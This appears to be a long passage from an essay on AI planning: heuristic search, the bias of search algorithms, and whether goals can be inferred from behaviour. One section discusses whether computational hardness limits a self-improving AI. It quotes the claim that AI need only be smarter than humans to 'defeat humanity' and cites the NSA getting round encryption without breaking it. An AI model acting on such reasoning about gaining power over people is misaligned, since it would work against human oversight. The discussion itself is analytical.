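With an error of three, the heuristic lets A\* skip only 34 states in the largest case, so a search with no heuristic would do nearly as well. Helmert and Röger found similar growth in a Blocks World task of moving one block from the top of a tower to the bottom. For 15 blocks, A\* must examine over 103 million states when the heuristic is too low by one.

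Real heuristics are usually much less accurate than this. Helmert and Mattmüller (2008), in *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, found that the better ones give estimates roughly proportional to the true cost, so the error grows with that cost. Some others can underestimate it by arbitrarily large factors.

The proof of this result covers only A\* and other algorithms that rely on the heuristic alone to decide which states they can skip. A planner that recognises that the balls are interchangeable need only track how many are in each room, and can then solve Gripper problems of any size efficiently. *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, a set of lecture slides (Ruml, 2024), therefore overstates the result by presenting it under the heading "Optimal Search is Provably Impractical".

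Helmert and Röger tried two optimal planners on the standard set of 20 Gripper problems, and neither solved more than eight, though planners that accept any plan solve the set in a few milliseconds. They conclude that the main difficulty in optimal planning "lies in proving that no shorter plan exists". A planner may therefore return the best plan without being able to prove that it is the best.

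### The argument from hardness

The technologist Ramez Naam has used complexity to argue against the idea that an AI could rapidly make itself far more intelligent. Most interesting real problems, he wrote, become much harder as they grow. The pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes and answers him in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which breaks this kind of argument into eight steps. For planning, four are enough:

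1. Real tasks contain hard problems.
2. Hard problems have no efficient exact method.
3. So an AI will not find the optimum.
4. So its power is limited.

Real tasks contain computationally hard problems. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, a 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, restates the argument for language models and gives everyday versions of NP-hard problems, such as packing a suitcase, seating wedding guests and scheduling a meeting for a dozen people.

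But NP-hardness concerns what happens as problems grow, and many everyday problems are small. The post's author warns that errands with 15 stops allow trillions of routes. A computer can instead consider about 246,000 situations, keeping only the quickest way into each, as in the courier's 20-stop round. Choosing among 20 items for a suitcase allows about a million combinations, and a computer can check them all.

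### Worst cases and typical cases

Hard problems probably have no exact method that is efficient as complexity theory defines the term. If so, every exact method will be slow on some large instances, but not necessarily on the ones people care about.

The courier's problem is the best-known example. The Korean bar tour from 2025, with 81,998 stops, was solved to proven optimality, as was a larger instance Gwern mentions, with 85,900 cities. By 2007, researchers had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum. On an eight-hour delivery round, a gap of that size would be about 14 seconds.

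Some planning problems behave similarly. Planners can translate a planning problem into satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets every constraint in a list. Gwern quotes results Jussi Rintanen published in 2012. On one satellite problem, with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million constraints, Rintanen's planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. On an airport problem, it found a plan with 85 time steps and proved that 65 were too few, so the shortest plan could have anywhere from 66 to 85 steps.

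Bylander had raised this possibility himself. He suggested looking at average running times and cited evidence that NP-complete problems are hard only within narrow ranges, though he noted there was little such research on PSPACE-complete problems.

These successes are weaker evidence for general-purpose planners than they may seem, partly because route-finding has had so much specialised work. In addition, Helmert points out that researchers mostly judge planners on a limited set of benchmarks, about half of which are closely related to transportation, and that most of those have a very simple structure. A planner's record on them may be a poor guide to problems without such structure. Some instances are also designed to be hard, such as the problems behind modern encryption, which nobody can solve at the sizes in use.

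### What follows about the optimum

An AI may well find the best plan for a small problem, or for a large one whose structure it can exploit, so the conclusion that it will not find the optimum is too broad.

Unless the usual assumptions of complexity theory are wrong, no planner can efficiently find the best plan for every problem that a format like Bylander's can express. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit, because the hardness results apply to every program that an ordinary computer can run. Faster hardware helps only a little with the worst cases. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for n items, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

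It seems reasonable, then, to expect planners to find good plans rather than the best ones on large problems without much structure. Which good plan a planner returns depends on its search, as it does in Blocks World when the planner makes an arbitrary choice at a deadlock.

### Why a missed optimum need not mean limited power

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an AI's power must be limited because it misses the optimal plan. Complexity limits apply to humans too, and an AI that competes with people only needs to plan better than they do. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, since "they'd merely need to be smarter than us".

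Approximation is the simplest way around a hard problem. A delivery firm whose routes are within 0.05% of the optimum has little reason to care that they aren't optimal. Naam's example of a hard problem was chemistry, where the exact physics is intractable, but Gwern points out that chemists use approximations that require far less computation.

A planner can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency obtained encrypted data without needing a faster way to solve the mathematical problems behind the encryption. It intercepted computers in the post, stole keys and exploited faulty software.

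Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large payoffs. By the usual rating formula, the chess program Komodo, at its 2016 rating, would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that is its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent gains a great deal by cutting its transport costs by one or two per cent.

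Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing intelligence grows with the square of the target level, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and so match its own intelligence. On a more charitable reading, each further gain takes more computation than the one before. Progress then depends on how much more computation the AI can get, and Naam's calculation holds that amount fixed.

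In the replies to the 2025 post, one commenter wrote that a language model doesn't have to solve a packing problem in words, because it can recognise the type of problem and call a specialised solver. The commenter added that people don't optimise their packing either, but leave something out or buy another bag. The post's author answered that real packing mixes hard computation with subjective judgements, and that it can be difficult even to write down everything that matters. The commenter agreed that it was difficult but denied that it was NP-hard, since people do it all the time.

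The author also mostly agreed with Gwern, and ended up calling complexity "a soft limit in some circumstances". This is close to Gwern's conclusion that complexity shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent, and it is a much weaker claim than the original argument needed.

Even so, Gwern's replies work better for some problems than others. Approximation helps only if a nearly correct solution is useful. A key with one wrong digit may decrypt nothing, and a college timetable with one clash still leaves some student unable to attend both classes. In Bylander's general setting, the hard part is finding any plan at all, so there may be no second-best plan to use instead. The planner then has to change the problem, for instance by adding a teaching hour, and it won't always have the power to do that.

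The argument that small advantages matter also applies to the gains a planner misses. If a one per cent improvement is worth a lot to a shipping company, a planner that stops one per cent short of the optimum leaves a valuable gain that a rival with a better search algorithm could capture.

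## How a search algorithm shapes the plan it returns

Two planners with the same goal, map and computer can return plans of very different quality because they search differently, even when the route has only three stops.

A courier starts at 0 on a straight road. She has to visit stops at 1, −2 and 5, in any order, and doesn't have to come back. The best plan is the one with the shortest total driving distance.

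| Order of stops | Distances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| −2, 1, 5 | 2 + 3 + 4 | 9 |
| 1, −2, 5 | 1 + 3 + 7 | 11 |
| 1, 5, −2 | 1 + 4 + 7 | 12 |
| 5, 1, −2 | 5 + 4 + 3 | 12 |
| −2, 5, 1 | 2 + 7 + 4 | 13 |
| 5, −2, 1 | 5 + 7 + 3 | 15 |

The shortest route has length 9. A planner that always picks the nearest remaining stop returns a route of length 11, and one that always picks the farthest returns a route of length 15, the longest of the six possible routes. The nearest-first route is longer than necessary because it starts with stop 1, the closest, which the courier would pass anyway on her way from −2 to 5.

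Looking further ahead helps only if the planner looks far enough. Suppose it compares all pairs of moves, makes the first move of the shortest pair and then plans again. Driving to 1 and then −2 covers a distance of 4, while −2 and then 1 covers 5, so she drives to 1 first. From there the shortest way to finish is −2 and then 5, for a total of 11. The planner has done more work than nearest-first but returned the same route, because its first comparison didn't count the long third move from −2 to 5. With three moves of lookahead, it compares whole routes and finds the shortest, which has a length of 9.

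### Searches that can go back

Unlike nearest-first, A\* can undo a move, because it keeps its unfinished routes on a list, ranked by g + h (distance so far plus a heuristic estimate of the distance left). For the courier, a simple heuristic is the distance to the farthest remaining stop, which never overestimates because she has to drive at least that far.

| Route continued | New routes and their scores, g + h |
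|---|---|
| (start) | 1: 1 + 4 = 5; −2: 2 + 7 = 9; 5: 5 + 7 = 12 |
| 1 | 1, −2: 4 + 7 = 11; 1, 5: 5 + 7 = 12 |
| −2 | −2, 1: 5 + 4 = 9; −2, 5: 9 + 4 = 13 |
| −2, 1 | −2, 1, 5: 9 + 0 = 9 |

A\* starts with stop 1, as nearest-first does. But both ways of continuing from there score more than 9, so it goes back and tries starting with stop −2. When it reaches a complete route that scores 9, every unfinished route scores at least 11, so A\* returns the optimum.

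Checking all those alternatives takes time. Weighted A\* saves some of it by multiplying the heuristic h by a weight W, so the score becomes g + W × h. *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) explains that this makes the search favor states that seem close to the goal. The search then tends to extend one promising route instead of comparing many.

If h never overestimates, the plan costs at most W times the optimum, C\*. The proof is short:

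1. Until the search ends, its list always contains some state on an optimal route that it has reached as cheaply as possible.
2. That state's score is g + W × h. Since h is no more than the true remaining cost, the score is at most W × C\*.
3. A complete plan has no remaining cost, so its score is simply its cost.
4. The search always takes the lowest score on the list, so it can't finish with a plan that costs more than W × C\*.

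Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality*, give a small example with W = 10. The best route has a cost of 20, but it passes through a state with a high estimate of the remaining cost. Multiplying that estimate by ten puts the state so far down the list that the search first reaches the goal by another route, whose cost of 22 is well below the guaranteed maximum of 200.

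Such a wide margin seems to be normal. Holte and colleagues ran weighted A\* on 568 competition problems with six heuristics and weights from 1.2 to 16. For five of the heuristics, the median plan was optimal at every weight, and three-quarters of the plans were less than 15 per cent above the optimal cost. However, the comparison included only problems that every setting could solve within half an hour, so they were fairly easy.

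Other values of W give other well-known algorithms. W = 0 removes the heuristic's influence and gives Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths. W = 1 gives ordinary A\*. As W grows without limit, the cost so far stops mattering, and *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) describes the result as greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state that seems closest to the goal. *GONDOR to the Rescue* (2026) describes greedy best-first search as the de facto state of the art for finding some plan quickly.

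Greedy search can return a bad plan even when its heuristic is perfect, because it ignores the distance already driven. Suppose a courier starts at 0 and must visit stops at 1, −2 and 5. After driving to 1, she has at least 10 left to drive. After driving to either −2 or 5, she has at least 7. Greedy search therefore treats −2 and 5 as equally good, although 5 is 3 farther from the start. If it lists new options in the order 1, −2, 5 and breaks ties by taking the oldest, it goes to −2, then breaks a tie between 1 and 5 by going to 1. The resulting route, −2, 1, 5, has a length of 9, the shortest possible. If it takes the newest option instead, it goes to 5, then −2, then 1, with a length of 15, the longest of any order.

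Real planners also need a rule for choosing between tied states. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes a planner that uses greedy best-first search by default and takes the oldest tied state first.

### Counting steps or counting cost

A search may also use a different measure from the one in its goal. *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful* (Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati, 2011) compares searches that rank partial plans by cost with searches that rank them by number of steps. In one example, a planner can move a counter up or down by one. Each step costs 1, except for wrapping between the lowest and highest numbers, which costs half the size of the counter.

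In a counter that runs from 0 to 1,023, suppose wrapping round costs 512 and every other step costs 1. To get from 0 to 1,022, a planner can count up 1,022 times, which costs 1,022, or count down twice, which costs 513. A search that tries plans in order of length finds the two-step plan almost at once. A search that tries them in order of cost first counts up through about 500 numbers, because reaching each of them costs less than wrapping round once.

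When the target is 717, searching by number of steps finds the higher-cost plan first. That plan counts down, taking 307 steps with a total cost of 818, while counting up takes 717 steps with a total cost of 717.

A\* both finds a plan and proves that it is the best, and Cushing and colleagues separate these two tasks. They argue that a planner with little time should rank candidate plans by number of steps rather than cost, since it mostly needs to find a plan. After finding one, their planner keeps searching and uses the cost of the best plan so far to rule out worse ones. With enough time, both rankings lead to the same optimum. If the user stops the search early, they may lead to different plans, or one may not have produced a plan yet.

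### Searches that discard options

A\* can need a lot of memory to store its list of unfinished routes. Hill climbing avoids this by keeping only one candidate and replacing it whenever it finds a better one nearby.

*Planning by Rewriting* (Ambite and Knoblock, 2011) describes a planner that quickly builds a valid plan, then repeatedly replaces parts of it to lower the cost. It has a plan ready whenever the user stops it. However, it can get stuck at a local optimum, a plan that no single allowed change can improve even though a better plan exists.

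Suppose the courier's planner starts with the worst route, (5, −2, 1), and may swap two neighbouring stops. Ambite and Knoblock describe two ways to choose a change. Best improvement checks every swap and takes the one that shortens the route most, which here gives (5, 1, −2), with length 12. The swaps from there give lengths of 12 and 15, so the planner is stuck. First improvement takes the first swap that helps. If it tries the first two stops first, it moves to (−2, 5, 1), with length 13. That is a smaller gain, but the next swap leads to the optimal route, (−2, 1, 5). If it had tried the last two stops first, it would also have got stuck at 12.

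The FF planner instead searches through states of the world. Ordinary hill climbing moves to the best state one action away. FF uses "enforced" hill climbing, which looks at all states one action away, then two, and so on, until it finds one with a lower heuristic value than the current state. It then commits to the actions that lead there and starts again. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) describes an extension of FF to problems with numbers, such as fuel levels. To save time, this planner considers only actions that a simplified version of the problem suggests. The result tends to be a chain of nearby improvements, even if passing through a state with a worse heuristic value would have led to a better plan.

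FF's first search fails if it commits to actions that leave no way to reach the goal. FF then discards everything and starts a greedy best-first search. *The FF Planning System* (2011) reports trying to solve this by restarting with random choices. On the problems tested, no restart did significantly better than the attempt before it, because they all ran into the same kind of dead end. Randomness removes a bias only if an arbitrary choice caused it, and these failures seem to have come from the problems' many dead ends and a search that couldn't back out of them.

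Beam search extends all its current partial plans by one action, keeps the best few and deletes the rest. The number it keeps is called the beam width. With the scores from the A\* table, a beam of width 1 keeps only stop 1 after the first move and ends with the route of 11. A beam of width 2 also keeps stop −2 and finds the route of 9.

Beam search therefore favours plans that look good at every stage. It permanently discards a plan whose beginning looks poor, much as Monte Carlo tree search may take too few samples of a good move after a bad start. The usual version also stops at the first level that contains a complete plan, which favours plans with few actions even if a longer one would cost less. Beam search may also find no plan even when one exists, so *Rectangle Search* (2023) calls it incomplete.

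A wider beam doesn't always help. Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022), in *Beam Search*, ran it on 100 instances of the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, with every width from 30 to 1,000. Solutions generally became shorter as the beam widened. But on average, 30 per cent of the widths gave a longer solution than the width just below them. (Translation programs that use beam search show a related effect.)

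One reason a wider beam can return a worse plan is what Lemons and colleagues call cuckoo nodes. Suppose a beam of width one keeps B, which leads to a good solution through D, while a beam of width two keeps both B and C. If C has two children with overly optimistic scores, they can take both places at the next level and push out D, which the narrower beam would have kept. To prevent this, Lemons and colleagues number the places in the beam and fill each one only with children of nodes in the same or earlier places, so C's children can't displace D. With this change, and a rule that the search continues while any candidate might still beat the best solution so far, a wider beam never returns a worse plan. However, the search sometimes has to pass over candidates with better scores.

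### Bias among equally good plans

A\* avoids all these losses if it has enough time and memory and a heuristic that never overestimates. It still returns only one optimal plan when there may be many. Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, counted the plans for competition problems in which every action costs the same. At least half of the problems they could count had more than 100 plans no longer than the best one known, and some had more than 10¹⁵. When they allowed plans to be 50 per cent longer, the median number of plans per problem rose above a million.

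A\* also needs a rule for breaking ties. *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (Fukunaga, 2026) analyses nine common rules, assuming a *consistent* heuristic, one whose estimate never falls by more than the cost of the step just taken. Under this assumption, all nine rules return a plan of optimal cost, but the number of states they examine can differ enormously. In one small maze, the start leads both to a corridor that reaches the goal and to a dead-end room. Among states that seem equally close to the goal, one rule takes the oldest and examines 10 states, while another takes the newest and examines 27 because it searches the whole room first. Reflecting the maze across its diagonal reverses the result. The gap grows without limit on larger mazes of this kind, so a planner with a fixed compute budget might return the optimum for one maze and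 nothing for its mirror image.

Even when A\* finishes, it may favour one optimal solution over another for reasons that have nothing to do with the goal. Paredes reported such a bias in *Structural Bias in Heuristic Search* (2023), and Paredes and colleagues later illustrated it with two routes from a start S to a goal G. One route goes through A and the other through B, and they meet at a junction K before reaching G. Every road costs 1, so each route costs 3. Suppose the heuristic estimates the remaining cost as 0.5 from A, 1.0 from B and 0.25 from K. The true remaining cost from both A and B is 2, so both estimates are too low, and A's is further off.

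A\* proceeds as follows:

1. A scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and B scores 1 + 1.0 = 2.0, so A\* continues from A. It reaches K at a cost of 2, which gives K a score of 2.25.
2. B now has the lowest score. Continuing from B, A\* reaches K again, also at a cost of 2.
3. A\* already has a way to reach K that is just as cheap, so it discards the new one.
4. It continues from K to G and returns the route through A.

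It will do this every time. It picks the route through A only because that route's estimate is more optimistic, and so less accurate. The paper's own estimates for A, B and K are 0.5, 1.75 and 0.25. They never overestimate, but they aren't consistent, because the estimate drops by 1.5 on the road from B to K, which has a weight of 1. The values above are consistent, so the bias doesn't depend on inconsistency.

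Breaking ties at random has no effect here, because A and B have different scores and never tie. A\* could instead toss a coin at K to decide which route to keep. That works for two routes, but with three, the last arrival has a one-in-two chance of surviving and each of the others only one in four. Giving the third arrival a one-in-three chance corrects this example, but fails when one of the arrivals already represents several merged routes, because those routes must share its chance. Choosing fairly requires counting all the equally good routes that each arrival represents, and A\* saves time by not exploring them all.

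Paredes's intended application was epidemiological simulations in which a planner chooses people's activities. If two ways to spend an afternoon are equally good and the planner always picks the same one, the simulation will put too many people in one place. A similar problem arises when developers train a machine-learning system on a planner's output. The system may learn patterns that come from the planner as if they were facts about the task.

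### A formal measure

Paredes and colleagues propose a general definition of planning bias. If a problem has N valid plans, an unbiased planner returns each with probability 1/N. Any other planner is biased, and the size of its bias is the distance between its probabilities and these equal ones.

A deterministic planner, which always returns the same plan for the same problem, is biased whenever more than one solution exists. It returns one plan with probability 1 and the others with probability 0, whereas an unbiased planner would return each with probability 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of solutions.

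Entropy offers a way to measure the bias. If P(s) is the probability that the planner returns plan s, its entropy is

H = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

summed over all plans, with zero for any plan that it never returns. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable the choice is. In a companion paper, Frank, Paredes and colleagues, in *Bias in Planning Algorithms*, show that for one common measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bias equals log₂|S| − H. With four valid plans, log₂|S| is 2:

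| Probabilities of the four plans | Entropy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 2 bits | 0 |
| ½, ¼, ¼, 0 | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 bits |

High entropy therefore means low bias. Paredes and colleagues mistakenly write that a planner with zero entropy is unbiased. Such a planner always returns the same plan, which is the greatest possible bias unless that plan is the only solution.

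Entropy is easier to estimate than the bias itself because it doesn't require a list of all the valid plans. But an estimate from a sample can mislead. If a planner returns two of 100 valid plans equally often and never returns the others, its entropy is 1 bit and the sample looks perfectly balanced, but its bias is log₂ 100 − 1, or about 5.6 bits.

Building an unbiased planner is hard. The obvious method, listing every plan and picking one at random, can take exponential time. Speck and colleagues' software can pick plans uniformly without listing them, after converting the problem into a suitable logical form. This worked for 335 of 1,094 competition problems when plans were limited to the length of the best known plan.

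### Whether a uniform choice is neutral

For the courier, a planner that always returns the best route has a bias of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and so does one that always returns the worst. The unbiased planner picks one of the six routes at random, and its routes have an average length of 12, which is longer than the nearest-first route. Under this definition, a preference for better plans counts as bias, so a planner has to be biased to do better than random choice on average.

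Research on search in general has similarly concluded that an algorithm needs a bias suited to its problem to be useful. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) argues that no algorithm can beat random sampling unless it is already biased towards its target, and that a bias towards one target is a bias against others. *The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off* (2019) restates the result as a theorem that, without bias, a single guess is as likely to succeed as a uniform random guess.

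Another problem with the uniform standard is that it depends on how one counts plans. Suppose two routes are equally good, but on one of them the courier hands over two parcels at the same door. She can do so in either order, so that route has two plans and the other has one. A uniform choice among plans then sends her along the two-parcel route two-thirds of the time, or half the time if the order of the parcels doesn't count. The standard also requires a finite number of plans, as Paredes and colleagues acknowledge. A courier who may drive round the block any number of times has infinitely many valid plans, and no probability distribution can make them all equally likely.

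Frank and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting only optimal plans as solutions. But this makes their measure of little use when a planner misses the optimum, as greedy search and hill climbing often do. A better definition would compare plans of equal utility, whether or not they are optimal. If a planner returned a route of length 12, it would compare that route with other routes of length 12.

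When the original measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it splits into two parts, one for the choice of utility level and one for the choice within that level. A planner that always returns the route 1, 5, −2 has a total bias of about 2.6 bits. That route is one of two, out of six, with a length of 12, so log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, comes from always returning that length. The remaining 1 bit comes from always choosing the same one of the two, and only this bit would count as bias under the restricted definition. A planner that always returns the route of length 9 would have no bias under that definition, because no other route is as short.

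The quality of the plan then needs a separate measure, because the best and worst routes score the same in bits. The extra cost over the optimum is more informative, at 0 for the best route, 2 for nearest-first and 6 for farthest-first.

A search algorithm's bias can be harmless, affecting only which of several equally good plans the planner returns, or harmful, making the plan worse than optimal. A\* run to completion with a suitable heuristic can have only the harmless kind, while greedy search can have both. In the courier example, the tie-breaking rule that only chooses between two optimal plans in A\* added 6 units of driving to the plan in greedy search.

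"Harmless" here means harmless by the planner's own utility function. Frank and colleagues suggest that a logistics planner might systematically favour truck drivers over pilots, or the reverse, among plans that are equally good for the company. They propose measuring bias in the properties of plans that people care about, such as who does the work, instead of in the plans themselves. Plans that differ only in an irrelevant order then count as the same, which also solves the problem with the two parcels. They doubt that the original measure is of much interest for a planner that returns a single plan, since every deterministic one fails it. They think it more useful to give ten planners the same problem, see whether the plans differ, and ask why.

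## Whether goals and algorithmic biases can be told apart from the answers

Giving ten planners the same problem reveals their biases only if they all have the same goal. This is easy to arrange with software that reads its goal from a file. With a person, or a program whose code nobody can read, an observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both the goal and the quality of the search from it.

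Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't distinguish an agent's goals from its biases. They discuss inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from somebody's actions. A reward function serves the same purpose as a utility function, but it gives a number to each action in each state. Most of these methods assume that people act optimally apart from random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic.

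### One turn, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, a rule for what to do in every state. All the limits and biases of the search are part of p. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Suppose a delivery van can take the bridge, which takes 30 minutes, or the ring road, which takes 20. Its navigation program has the goal of saving time, but it checks roads in alphabetical order and accepts the first that takes 35 minutes or less. The van takes the bridge. Someone who sees only the turn could explain it in any of these ways:

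| Planner | Reward for bridge | Reward for ring road | Better road by this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first road within 35 minutes (the true pair) | −30 | −20 | Ring road |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Bridge |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Ring road |
| Indifferent: takes the bridge whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Neither |
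| Reverses the sign of every reward, then acts like the true planner | 30 | 20 | Bridge |

All five pairs produce the same turn, but they disagree about which road would serve the goal better. Anyone who wants to help needs to know that. (The anti-greedy pair gives the right advice only by luck, because there are just two roads.)

Watching the van at more junctions wouldn't help, because the greedy explanation fits any behaviour. It gives a reward of 1 to whatever the van does at each junction and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward function is.

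An AI that acts on a guess about the reward could therefore do a lot of damage. Regret is the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

If an observer may choose the goal to fit the behaviour, the greedy pair makes every planner optimal, so no answer can disprove the claim that planners find the best plan. The claim that answers are a joint product of goal and algorithmic bias can't be disproved either, because some pair always fits. Testing either claim requires evidence about the goal that doesn't come from the answers.

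### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Any set of data fits many theories, and scientists usually prefer the simplest one, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule might seem to exclude the greedy pair, whose reward function is just a record of what the van did.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They argue as follows:

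1. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any compatible pair into the policy. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few short instructions turn the policy into the greedy, anti-greedy or indifferent pair.
3. All three of these "degenerate" pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

The sign-reversed pair is also a problem, because it is only about two minus signs longer than the true one. Simplicity therefore gives hardly any reason to think the van's program is trying to save time rather than trying to waste it and doing the opposite of what that goal requires.

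How large a difference "almost" covers depends on the programming language. If a language is designed so that the symbol 0 stands for the true pair, then the true pair has the shortest description. The argument applies only to languages in which basic operations, such as picking the largest number or reversing a sign, are short to write.

Even then, it shows only that the degenerate pairs are simple. The true pair might be just as simple, but Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons for conjecturing that, for humans, it isn't. First, an account of someone's biases has to be very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as irrational, and may change their minds when questions are reordered, so choosing a pair seems to add information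 that the behaviour doesn't contain. Third, after thousands of years of interest in human rationality, nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

A critic replied that this shows that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than its rivals. Human behaviour is also complex, and the shortest program that generates it may start with the person's real goals and real way of planning, then apply the planning to the goals. The degenerate pairs contain the behaviour, so their shortest descriptions would then have to include that program and would be slightly longer than the true pair's. The critic didn't believe this was the case, only that the paper hadn't ruled it out. The critic also objected that the same argument would count equally against physics, where somebody could replace the laws of nature with a "law" that lists everything that happens.

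Armstrong answered that the true pair has to contain extra information, namely how far each action falls short of the best one. This shortfall is always zero under the greedy and indifferent explanations and the same at every step under the anti-greedy one, but it varies between situations under the true explanation. He compared the pairs to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one, the second file must be larger, unless the second picture follows easily from the first. The critic objected that this assumed what Armstrong was trying to show. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to derive the biases from the behaviour, but he took the failure to find one as evidence that none exists.

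He also rejected the comparison with physics. Physicists could solve their problem with unlimited data and computing power, but someone who could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide which of the person's actions were mistakes.

The critic seems right that the conjecture is unproved, and for software it may often be false. The shortest description of the van's turns at ten thousand junctions is probably a road map plus the rule "first road within 35 minutes, in alphabetical order", not a list of ten thousand turns. But finding that rule doesn't reveal the goal. The goal may be to save time, with a search that stops early, or it may only be to arrive within 35 minutes. In the second case, the bridge is as good as any road and alphabetical order just breaks the tie. The description is equally short either way. The sign-reversed pair also remains, and a margin of two symbols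 is too small to rely on because changing the programming language could reverse it.

### Assuming a planner and inferring the goal

People often agree when they judge each other's goals, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. Researchers can make these assumptions explicit by choosing a particular kind of limited planner and asking which goal would have made it act as the agent did.

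In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume the agent is a planner with a random search budget. It runs a noisy version of A\* and may give up after any state it examines. When it does, it follows a partial plan towards a promising state and searches again from there. Their inference program keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program extends the plans and gives more weight to the hypotheses that match the moves.

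In one test, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key too early and can no longer reach the gem. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a planner with a small search budget could easily make that mistake.

The rival method assumed a *noisily optimal* agent. Such an agent knows the true value of every action and usually takes one of the best, with random errors. One version of this method worked out the values by sampling states at random. Another, the "oracle" version, knew in advance which states the agents would visit, which no real observer could. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and then after three-quarters of the agent's moves:

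| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Noisily optimal | Noisily optimal, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

The limited-planner method was usually better early on, but the oracle version overtook it in every task by the three-quarter mark. The ordinary noisily optimal method did no better than guessing in two tasks, because its calculations hadn't converged. Its poor results there are evidence that finding optimal behaviour takes a lot of computation, but they are weak evidence about whether optimality is a bad assumption. The limited-planner method also had the advantage that the suboptimal test runs came from the same model of planning it assumed.

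The comparison with people is better evidence, although it was small. Eight people watched ten runs, six of them suboptimal or failed, and judged the agent's goal as it moved. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-planner method and 0.51 with those of the oracle version. Three-quarters of the way through runs produced by five people, the limited-planner method ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem maze and 73 per cent in block words. But when the agents in block words used a cruder heuristic than the method assumed, its accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent, partly because the agents behaved so erratically.

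This is consistent with the theorem because the program chose from a list of only 3 to 20 goals, and the list for the maze didn't include avoiding the blue gem. A short list of sensible goals and a known type of planner rule out most of the problematic pairs of goal and planner before the inference starts.

### Inferring the limits as well

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, tried to infer an agent's goal and compute budget together. In their example, an agent goes to an orange star when both it and a blue star are easy to find, but to the blue star when the route to the orange one is complicated. If the agent's preference between the stars is fixed, the change must come from its search. To draw that conclusion, an observer has to assume that the reward depends on the star and not on the difficulty of the maze.

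Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount to the agent. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method predicted 44 per cent of their next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a noisily optimal model. It recovered how far ahead the agents looked almost perfectly, and they attribute the remaining errors to wrongly inferred rewards. The method therefore recovered the search limits better than the goals, even with the correct search algorithm built in.

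For human chess, they first trained a value function on about six million moves and then fitted search budgets for different groups of players, rather than inferring both together. The budgets rose with players' ratings and the time allowed, as expected. But the model predicted 44.17 per cent of moves, only slightly more than the 43.77 per cent predicted by a model that varied how far players relied on search instead of their first instincts.

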